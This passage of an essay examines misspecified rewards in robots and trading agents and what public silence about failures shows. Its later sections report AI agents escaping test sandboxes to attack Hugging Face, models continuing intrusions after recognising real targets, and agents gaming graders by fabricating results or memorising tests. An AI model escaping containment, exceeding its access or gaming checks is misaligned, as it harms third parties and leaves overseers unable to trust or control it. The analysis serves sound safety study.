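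These experiments show that people can miss slow faults and accept bad advice, but none of them used a policy with a wrong reward. A supervisor who misses a steering fault would probably find a slightly wrong objective even harder to spot.

### When a contained failure is a success

An engineer might object to the word "hidden". A lift has an emergency brake because cables can break, and we don't say that the brake hides this danger. Similarly, if a robot's filter prevents every collision, the robot is safe, even if its policy would have caused collisions without the filter.

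This view has good theoretical support. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a safety filter can become as good as the best policy that obeys the safety rules, provided the filter stays on, prevents every safety violation, and restricts the policy no more than necessary. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also says that a policy may come to depend on its filter, and that this is not a problem if the filter remains in use.

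But "best" in the proof means best according to the reward the designers wrote. A collision filter can't correct a reward that encourages uncomfortable braking, and most real filters won't be perfect even at preventing collisions.

The capped trader also shows that a cap may not contain all the harm. Each order of 20 units still moves the price by 0.02 and earns the bank 200 on its contracts, at the expense of the investors on the other side. After 1,000 orders, those investors have lost 200,000. The cap hides this harm by making each loss small enough to go unnoticed.

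It also matters whether the designers know what the safeguard is doing. If they deliberately left collisions to the filter and documented the decision, they have simply divided the work between two parts of the system. If they believe the policy is safe by itself, someone may later remove the filter to save computing time. Gadipudi and colleagues' filter, for example, took 16.9 milliseconds per step with 20 robots, while their policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

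### Logs that could expose a wrong reward

Records of filter activations, limit hits and human overrides could help a company tell whether a safeguard is catching occasional errors or constantly blocking actions that a wrong reward encourages.

| Log | Pattern expected from occasional errors | Pattern expected from a wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Filter activations | Scattered, often after a sensor fault or in an unusual situation | Frequent corrections of the same kind of action |
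| Limit hits | Mostly when the task requires a large action | Whenever a larger action would earn more reward |
| Human overrides | The system misread the situation | The system read the situation correctly and still chose badly |

A filter log should include the policy's proposed action, the action the system took instead, and the policy's estimate of the reward for each. When a human overrides the system, engineers also need enough information to replay the situation in a simulator and see what the system would have done next. California's disengagement reports give brief reasons for each takeover but contain much less information than this.

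An agent with a wrong reward may still trigger few interventions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies train with the same filter they will later use and learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. The capped trader could likewise learn to propose exactly 20 units every time, which would leave the log of rejected orders empty. The bank would learn more by recording how often the agent trades at its limit and comparing those trades with what the client asked for. This would reveal an agent that bought 20 units on days when the client wanted none.

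Even a clear pattern of bad proposals may come from poor learning rather than a wrong reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows this with a small teaching example in which an agent can end its run by falling into a pit. If the pit is worth 5 points, the best policy avoids it, so an agent that jumps in has learned badly. The researchers at first mistook this case for reward hacking. Above about 7.8 points, the best policy is to jump in. An agent trained with a pit worth 20 points also jumped in, but there the cause was the wrong reward.

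They could tell the cases apart because the example is small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. A robot company usually can't do this, but it could retrain the policy in a simulator with the filter off. If the dangerous proposals disappear as the policy gains experience, the reward is probably adequate. If the proposals persist or become more common as the policy earns more reward, the reward needs changing.

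Companies may already have some of the necessary data. In a survey of 34 people who develop autonomous systems, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) found that the most common form of monitoring was checking whether variables stayed within set ranges. Such checks can record when a system hits a limit. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes tracking violations continuously and raising an alarm when their rate changes. But a reward that was wrong from the start might produce violations at a steady rate and set off no alarm, so the company would also need to look at the cause of each violation.

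The records may be hard to combine. According to *TRACE* (2026), companies typically log human actions, the controller's commands, active constraints and failures separately, and rarely synchronize the logs. If a safety driver takes control half a second after the filter changes the car's path, an engineer needs both records on the same clock to know which came first.

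## What the absence of public cases does and does not show

Outsiders cannot see a company's logs. They know only that public cases of misspecified rewards in deployed robots and trading systems are very rare. How much they can infer about the rewards from this depends on how likely a case would have been to become public if many of the rewards were wrong.

*Missing data as data* gives the example of a city burglary survey. If 99% of residents answer and nobody reports a burglary, burglary there is at least rare. If only 10% answer, the absence of reports is much weaker evidence that burglary is rare.

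### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule turns this idea into arithmetic. Let F be the hypothesis that few rewards are wrong, M the hypothesis that many are, and N the observation that there are no public cases. Then

$$\frac{P(F \mid N)}{P(M \mid N)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(N \mid F)}{P(N \mid M)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before looking at the public record. The second, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the absence of public cases is under each hypothesis. If companies almost never publish failures caused by reward misspecification, that absence is nearly certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

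In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer discusses a common version of this principle, which he calls the Probabilistic View. It holds that absence of evidence is evidence of absence when people would strongly expect to find evidence. Under Bayes' rule, however, missing evidence shifts the odds a little even when that expectation is weak.

### Two hundred invented systems

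Suppose 200 deployed systems each have their own reward function, and half of the rewards are wrong. A wrong reward has a 0.2 chance of causing a visible fault. Someone notices a visible fault with probability 0.5, traces it to the reward with probability 0.3, and then publishes it with probability 0.05. All these numbers are invented.

Multiplying the four chances gives 0.0015 for each wrong reward, so 100 wrong rewards should produce 0.15 public cases on average. When the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing none is about

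$$P(\text{none}) \approx e^{-\lambda}$$

which is 0.86 here. If only 5% of the rewards are wrong, the expected number is 0.015 and the chance of seeing none is 0.985.

| Chance of publication | No cases, if half the rewards are wrong | No cases, if 5% are wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.985 | 1.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 8.7 |

Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely would end up 53% confident that few rewards are wrong if the chance of publication is low, and 90% confident if it is high. Confidence would also reach 90% with the low chance if there were 3,200 systems instead of 200, because only the expected number of cases matters.

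The calculation assumes that each company decides independently whether to publish, but similar legal advice might keep them all quiet. If there is a 5% chance that every company publishes and a 95% chance that none does, the average chance of publication is still 0.05. However, the probability of silence is now about 0.95 even if half the rewards are wrong, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.04.

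Reading a few reward functions would be far more informative. Suppose an auditor who can recognise any wrong reward examines ten of the 200, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. This would happen about 0.1% of the time if half the rewards were wrong and 60% of the time if 5% were, so it would multiply the odds that 5% are wrong, rather than half, by about 600.

### How Swiss vets would miss an infection

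Veterinary researchers use the same kind of calculation for real diseases. *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* (Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk, 2008) models how well farmers' reports would reveal brucellosis, a disease that makes sheep and goats miscarry.

For Switzerland, they assumed that a farmer who had seen more than one miscarriage would call a vet with a probability of about 0.2, that the vet would take a sample with probability 0.5, and that the test would detect the infection with probability 0.95. The chance of finding the disease in a large infected flock was therefore about 0.1. For Bosnia and Herzegovina, where brucellosis is common and farmers watch for it, they put the probability of a call at 0.5 and of a sample at 0.65, which raised the overall chance to about 0.3. In the smallest flocks the chance was zero in both countries,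 because the model never produced a second miscarriage there and a single one would not prompt a call.

Hadorn and colleagues then estimated how likely the reports were to reveal at least one infected flock in a year if 0.2% of flocks had the disease. The probability was 29% for Switzerland and 76% for Bosnia. A year without reports would therefore be much weaker evidence that the disease was absent in Switzerland, where the last case was in 1985, than in Bosnia. Since 1998, the Swiss authorities have also tested a random sample of animals every year.

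Many of the model's inputs were expert guesses, and the Bosnian figure is for an imaginary country that had already eliminated the disease. The contrast is more reliable than the percentages. It shows that people can fail to report a problem because they don't expect it, even if they have nothing to hide.

Reports of a problem can rise quickly once people know to look for it. In Switzerland, farmers and vets reported three suspected cases of bluetongue, a livestock disease, in the first five months of 2007. After an information campaign in June, they reported 24 in four months. Switzerland confirmed its first case in October, and farmers and vets reported 61 suspected cases in November. Some of the increase may have come from the disease spreading, but Hadorn and colleagues attribute much of it to awareness. A first well-documented case of specification gaming in a warehouse could have a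 similar effect, because other engineers would then know to check the reward when a robot arm behaved oddly.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to interpret a record of zero events. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. An event with probability p fails to occur in all n trials with probability

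$$(1-p)^n$$

and this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided n is above 30.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent's known risk was only 0.15%, and doctors might reasonably expect the new one's to be similar. When Winkler and colleagues included this expectation in the calculation, the upper limit fell to 0.11%.

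Someone studying commercial rewards would also need a starting estimate of how often they are misspecified. Published rewards for driving suggest a fairly high one, but they come from research rather than products.

If experts had thoroughly examined 200 systems and found no wrong rewards, the rule of three would put the share of wrong rewards below 1.5%. Public silence about 200 systems is not the same as 200 such examinations. In the invented example, a wrong reward has only a 0.0015 chance of becoming a public case, so the limit becomes

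$$\frac{3}{200 \times 0.0015} = 10$$

The upper limit on the share of wrong rewards is therefore 1,000%, which rules out nothing. With the high estimate of the chance of publication, the limit is still 62.5%. Even this calculation can't be done for real systems, because nobody has counted how many are in use and the chance of publication is a guess.

Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is, and recommends applying the rule of three to clinical trials, where the number of patients is known. The result still depends on how hard the researchers looked. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, note that active monitoring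 and checklists find substantially more side effects than waiting for patients to complain.

A few official investigations of trading and driving software come closer to proper trials. Investigators or courts learned in detail how the software worked in Uber's fatal crash, Knight Capital's runaway orders and Coscia's spoofing. In all three cases, the software at fault followed written rules and had no reward to game, so none of them counts as a useful trial. Even if all three counted, the exact upper limit would be 63%.

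### What the four explanations predict

Brewer objects to the Probabilistic View because scientists who study the distant past often draw conclusions from the absence of evidence they had little hope of finding. He argues that this can still be justified because they can use the gap as a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The lack of public cases of reward misspecification can be useful in the same way, because the four possible explanations for it make different predictions about evidence that someone could still collect.

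| Explanation | Audits of rewards | Former employees, leaks and court documents | Insurers' records | Effect of loosening safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are rare because rewards are good enough | Few serious flaws | Little beyond problems fixed in testing | Few losses caused by rewards | Little change |
| Few systems optimise a reward | Few reward functions to read | Software bugs and bad forecasts | Losses with other causes | Little change |
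| Safeguards stop the failures | Many flaws | Filters that keep correcting the same action | Few losses | New failures |
| Companies keep failures private | Many flaws | Real failures that nobody announced | Losses that never reached the news | More of the failures that already happen |

Audits could distinguish the first two explanations from the last two. Insurers' records might then distinguish between the last two, because insurers pay for warehouse damage even when the press doesn't report it. But the insurer would still need to find out what caused the damage, and people filing claims are unlikely to mention a reward function.

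Lawsuits are a less reliable sign. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that the number of filings reflects the legal market's response to AI as much as the underlying harm. After one well-publicised win in a case about a robot's reward, lawyers might bring a dozen more, even if robots had not become any worse.

Hiding serious failures would require many people to stay quiet for years, but engineers change jobs, and some of them talk. Each year without a credible account from a former employee is therefore weak evidence that companies aren't hiding major failures, and much weaker evidence that they aren't hiding minor ones. An engineer who recorded a warehouse arm's double grabs as a vision problem has no secret to reveal, and few journalists would be interested in a trading program that slightly overpaid.

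If companies are keeping cases secret, some should appear when they disclose more. Tesla's release of its robotaxi crash narratives was a small test. None of the narratives described a fault in a reward, but crash narratives rarely would, so that result was to be expected under all four explanations.

The claims companies don't make may also be informative. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* describes sources that want an audience to believe something but have to be accurate. If such a source stays silent, the audience can infer that it doesn't believe what it would like to say. A robot maker would benefit from announcing that independent experts had examined its reward and found no flaws, so one that has never said this may never have commissioned such a review. But it might also stay silent to protect its methods, which makes silence weak evidence about any particular company.

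Hadshar faced a similar question about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. All the examples she found came from demonstrations, and she could not tell whether the problem would never seriously affect AI systems or would appear only once they became more goal-directed.

### The optimistic and the worried reading

An optimist can argue that companies lose money when their robots or trading programs misbehave, so they have a strong incentive to find a bad reward before their customers do. Banks have apparently used learned execution programs for years without a known case of reward misspecification, and Waymo's cars have a good safety record by the company's own figures. If bad rewards were making driverless cars behave outrageously, bystanders or regulators would very probably have noticed, and a flaw that never causes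 noticeable trouble may not be worth worrying about.

One worrying explanation for the absence of public cases is that wrong rewards are common but outsiders can't see them. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested ranked crashing above staying parked, and about half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment wrote a wrong reward for a very simple task. Researchers could trace the failure of a deployed healthcare algorithm because they knew it was predicting cost. If wrong rewards were common everywhere, we would expect this pattern, with flaws found only where people can inspect the objective. Hadshar also points out that people game measures of success in economics, education and healthcare, so it would be surprising if commercial robots were exempt. A mildly wrong reward would also produce years of apparently normal operation.

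The optimistic argument is convincing for dramatic failures on public roads but much weaker for warehouses and trading desks. The worried argument also has a gap, because companies may write better rewards than the researchers whose work is public, and researchers look especially hard for flaws. Wrong rewards are probably common in deployed systems that optimise a reward, and most of their effects are probably mild or contained. The evidence that they are common comes from research on how people write rewards, and the lack of public cases barely strengthens or weakens it.

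### Why the collected examples cannot give a rate

Neither a lack of public cases nor a long list of them can show how common misspecified rewards are. Calculating a rate requires the number of failures and the number of systems that could have failed. Krakovna's list provides neither, because it is a selection of striking failures and nobody recorded the systems that worked properly.

Even percentages within a collection depend on who publishes. *The Agent Incident Registry* contains 487 records, all but 46 of them about generative systems such as coding agents. Among the generative cases in which the agent itself acted, 24% involved real harm. Removing the records from the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%, because some sources mainly publish security researchers' demonstrations. In the whole registry, only 5 of the 285 records from responsible disclosures and research demonstrations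 involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202.

Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI produces more reports, while individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Analyses can also omit some large companies. Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave out firms that file nothing with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents in the databases than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

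A single database entry can greatly change a total. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between about 10,000 and 110,000. Most of that increase apparently came from a few entries about large groups of users, at least one of them based on a statement by OpenAI. If one large warehouse operator published its internal failure log, the number of known robot cases could jump in the same way.

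Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That recommendation seems to apply to the share of trading programs whose rewards cause real failures, which might well be as low as 0.1% or as high as 50%, a 500-fold range.

Direct checks would narrow that range, but only slowly at first. Suppose experts examine 20 of 200 systems and find no wrong rewards. Without assuming anything about the other 180, they can conclude only that between 0% and 90% of the rewards are wrong. If the 20 systems were a random sample, the same result would put the upper limit at about 14%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) applies bounds of the first type, developed by the economist Charles Manski, to incident databases, where they widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. It suggests working with the companies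 that run the systems, since their audit data is the most direct source of the missing totals.

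## What follows for agents with more freedom to act

Suppose a company has sold warehouse robot arms for years without a known reward failure and now wants to sell a robot that walks around the building and decides for itself what to move. The company could argue that it must write good rewards because its arms rarely went wrong, and that a new robot with a reward written the same way will rarely go wrong too.

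The arms' tight limits may have hidden a bad reward, which weakens this argument. But the argument would fail even if an auditor had found the reward right for everything the arms could do, because the reward could still be wrong about actions they can't take yet.

For example, an imaginary kitchen robot earns 1 point for each plate it removes from the table and loses 0.1 points a minute. It can put plates only in the dishwasher. Clearing ten plates this way takes ten minutes and scores 9. A later model, with the same reward, can also open the rubbish bin. Throwing the ten plates away takes two minutes and scores 9.8.

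In general, let A be the set of strategies available under the old limits, and B a larger set that includes all of A. If R is the expected reward, then

$$\max_{b \in B} R(b) \ge \max_{a \in A} R(a)$$

Loosening the limits on an agent never lowers the highest reward it can get, but it can make the result worse for the owner. If a robot has cleared ten thousand tables by putting the dishes in the dishwasher, that is good evidence of how it will clear the next thousand under the same limits. It is almost no evidence of whether the robot will throw the dishes away once it can reach the bin.

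Predictions that freer agents will fail badly are uncertain too. One researcher Hadshar interviewed said that arguments about misalignment rely on extrapolating how a system's training will carry over to new conditions, which is notoriously hard.

### What changes with more freedom

An agent can gain freedom in several ways, and a company may change only one of them at a time:

- Range of actions: a trading agent that could only time an order may now choose what to buy.
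- Length of task: a robot that picked up one item may now tidy a whole room.
- Strength of optimisation: the company trains the policy for longer, or lets it consider more options before it acts.
- Speed against supervision: the agent acts faster, or runs in more copies, than people can check.
- Learning after release: the policy keeps changing with experience.

The best evidence on these changes comes from software agents built on language models. By 2026 these agents could run programs, edit files and work for days, and several of their failures had become public.

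### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environments and reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity, and the tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products.

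The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on July 20, a day after a security alert, and announced this on July 21. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent use the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

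Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

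Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They could already produce the expected answer by cheating, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI focuses more on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their efforts to get past the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. They relied on AI to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long. They didn't study how training had produced the behaviour, so their report can't show whether a wrong reward was the original cause.

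The attack itself is a doubtful case of specification gaming. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how agents found their answers, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

OpenAI describes a clearer case from training, in which an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it into its answer and earned a high reward. OpenAI also found that related kinds of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The rewards reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the July tests.

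### Anthropic's search of its own tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April.

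Anthropic had told the models to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated network. It had also told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Much of the time, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. This resembles a perception error more than a wrong reward, because their actions would have been acceptable if the systems had been simulated.

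That explanation doesn't fully account for four of the six runs, in which an older model recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the open connection supports it.

| Case | Was a system optimising? | Is the objective known? | Did the behaviour score at least as well? | Was it unwanted? |
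|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied software package in OpenAI's training | Yes | Yes, to OpenAI | Yes, it earned a high reward | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, the test's scoring rule | Doubtful, because it added nothing to the score | Yes |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes | Yes, finding the hidden text | Not reported | Yes, although the task was to attack a simulated target |

### More freedom or more disclosure

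These incidents don't by themselves show that freer agents fail more often than robots or trading programs, because the two AI companies disclosed far more than a bank or a robot maker usually does. Anthropic looked for its incidents only because OpenAI had published, and the two affected organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. If both companies had kept quiet, the public would have known about an unexplained attack on Hugging Face and nothing about the other three incidents.

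Software agents also leave unusually good records. Anthropic could search 141,006 transcripts in which the models often wrote down their reasoning. A bank that searched its execution program's logs just as thoroughly would find orders and prices but no explanation of why the program placed those orders.

Controlled tests provide better evidence, because the researchers look equally hard for failures in every condition. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models practical computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. One agent had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It passed the automatic check by making up plausible figures and submitting an empty file in place of the model.

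Thaman then made the shortcuts harder to use, for instance by blocking the agents' access to files they didn't need. The share of runs with an exploit fell by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to about 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. Restricting an agent's access can therefore hide most of its tendency to cheat, and restoring that access would presumably bring the cheating back.

OpenAI found an even larger difference in a new test after the July incident. Its models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used for ChatGPT. But this setup changed the models' instructions as well as what they could do, so tighter limits can't explain the whole effect.

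So wider access does expose behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden. The evidence that a wrong reward causes this behaviour is less direct, because Thaman observed finished models and could not inspect the rewards companies had used to train them.

More freedom can also reduce cheating if it lets an agent stop or report a problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards its models for reporting a broken task or stopping. A warehouse robot could similarly be allowed to call for help with a stuck parcel, though it would do so only if its reward made that worthwhile.

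### Longer tasks and stronger optimisation

The evidence on longer tasks is suggestive but mixed. In *SpecBench*, the widest gaps between coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A wide gap can also mean that the agent couldn't build a large program whose parts worked together. In some cases the agent had unmistakably gamed the tests, such as by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

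*SWE-Marathon* (2026) suggests that long tasks might encourage cheating partly because cheating takes less work. Its software tasks can take hours, and attempts to cheat used only 5% to 45% as much text as honest attempts at the same task. Agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 audited tasks. None of these attempts earned a reward, so strong checks can work even on very long tasks.

More reinforcement learning seems to increase cheating in at least one pair of models. Thaman compared two versions of a DeepSeek model with the same design and initial training. The version trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the version trained mainly by imitating examples. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

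A more capable model is not necessarily more likely to cheat. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested tried to cheat in its security tests, but it found no clear trend by capability. The lack of a clear trend, like *SpecBench*'s results, differs from the pattern in Pan and colleagues' simulations. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its capability.

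Low rates of cheating on easy tasks can also be misleading. Some models in Thaman's benchmark almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more often on harder versions. A company that tested its agent only on tasks that are easy to solve honestly might miss this behavior.

### Supervision and learning after release

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that agents can act faster than their supervisors respond. More than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours of its creation on July 8. Early on July 11, one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others joined the attack that day. OpenAI's alert came eight days later. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running on those tests.

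The investigators could not keep up without AI, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of it in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

This problem probably applies more to trading than to robotics. Knight Capital's faulty router did its damage in under an hour. A warehouse robot usually moves slowly enough for someone to stop it, if that person is watching and can tell that something is wrong.

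There is much less evidence about learning after release. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden copy of the solution they could access. The models often needed several games to discover this shortcut, but almost always used it again once they had. Their underlying policies never changed, so the result is only a rough guide to a robot that keeps training in its owner's home. It does show that an agent that remembers what worked can learn to repeat a shortcut even when its policy is frozen.

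### Robots and trading agents in early use

General-purpose robots have begun working outside laboratories, but usually in narrow jobs. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory. It said the forearm was the part that failed most often. Because the robots did only one job at BMW, their record supports a forecast for similar factory jobs but not for a robot that runs a household.

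Human operators may be responsible for some of home robots' successes. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it planned to let its staff control the robot remotely for chores the robot had not learned. If a NEO tidied a home successfully, outsiders could learn little from that about any reward used to train it, unless 1X also published how much of the work its staff had done.

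The closest thing to reward gaming by a robot of this kind is still Luo and colleagues' physical arm, which learned to pull the wrong drawer more often. Its task was only to open one drawer. A robot that tidies a whole kitchen would need a judge that scores many more outcomes, and the judge could get any of them wrong.

In October and November 2025, a company called Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures in a public contest called Alpha Arena. Two made a profit, and the better one gained about 22%. The other four lost money, one of them more than 60%.

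These losses are not specification gaming. An agent that is supposed to make money and loses most of what it has is doing badly by its own objective, so the third condition isn't met. A high profit made in a way the owner didn't want would be more worrying.

The contest was unlikely to reveal that, even though the agents chose their own trades. A $10,000 account is far too small to move the price of a major cryptocurrency, so manipulation would not have paid. The contest also lasted less than three weeks, too short to expose a strategy that risks a rare, enormous loss.

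Financial firms mostly control their agents more tightly than Nof1 did, so even very good records from these firms will provide little evidence about freer trading agents for some time.

### Whether experience carries over

Years of work with limited systems surely teach a company how to write rewards, run tests and investigate odd behaviour, and these skills will still be useful when the limits change. To rely on the old safety record as well, the company would have to show that the new agent faces much the same choices as the old one, or that its reward still ranks outcomes correctly when the agent has new choices. For example, engineers could check how the kitchen robot's reward ranks outcomes involving the bin before building a robot that can open it.

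The opposing view is that an agent's behaviour under tight limits is almost no guide to its behaviour without them. Simulations of trading agents partly support this. Goldstein reports that agents rewarded for profit learned to manipulate prices once they could plan ahead. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, called the attack a major warning shot on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and said it might be the last one we get.

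To establish this view for robots and trading, someone would have to loosen the limits on real systems and find that their earlier behaviour didn't predict the results. The July incident can't replace that test, because if experience carries over poorly from one set of limits to another, it should also carry over poorly from software agents to warehouse robots.

### Loosening limits in stages

A company could instead loosen the limits in small steps and measure the results after each one. In the example of the imaginary trading agent, a 20-unit limit hid the wrong reward. If the bank raised the limit to 40, the agent would buy 40 units whether or not the client needed them. The bank would learn that the reward was wrong while each order still moved the price by only 0.04.

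The bank would have to compare the agent's orders with the client's instructions, because the reward would go up at every stage. It would also need to decide in advance what result would make it restore the old limit, and be able to do so quickly.

Detecting rare failures takes many trials. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500. If a new household robot had a serious fault at that rate, a test of 3,000 chores would have an 88% chance of missing it. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that high would take about 70,500 chores without a failure. A thousand homes with one chore a day could provide these in ten weeks, but if the fault did occur at that rate, about three of the homes would experience it.

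Even that calculation holds only if failures are independent, but four of Anthropic's six runs involved the same test and the same organisation. A company could run thousands of trials in ordinary kitchens and miss a failure that happens almost every time in one unusual kitchen.

Small steps may not provide any warning either, if performance can collapse as suddenly as it did in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. Expanding an agent's freedom in stages is therefore much safer where a failure does little harm and can be reversed, such as a misplaced parcel, than where the first failure could injure someone.

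The method also depends on knowing what the limits are. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly believed that their agents had no open access to the internet, so the agents had far more freedom than anyone had intended. A bank can reduce this risk by having the exchange or broker enforce an order limit outside the agent's own software. A robot maker can fit a weaker motor, whose limits no control policy can override, but a robot too weak to hurt anyone may also be unable to do useful work such as lifting shopping.
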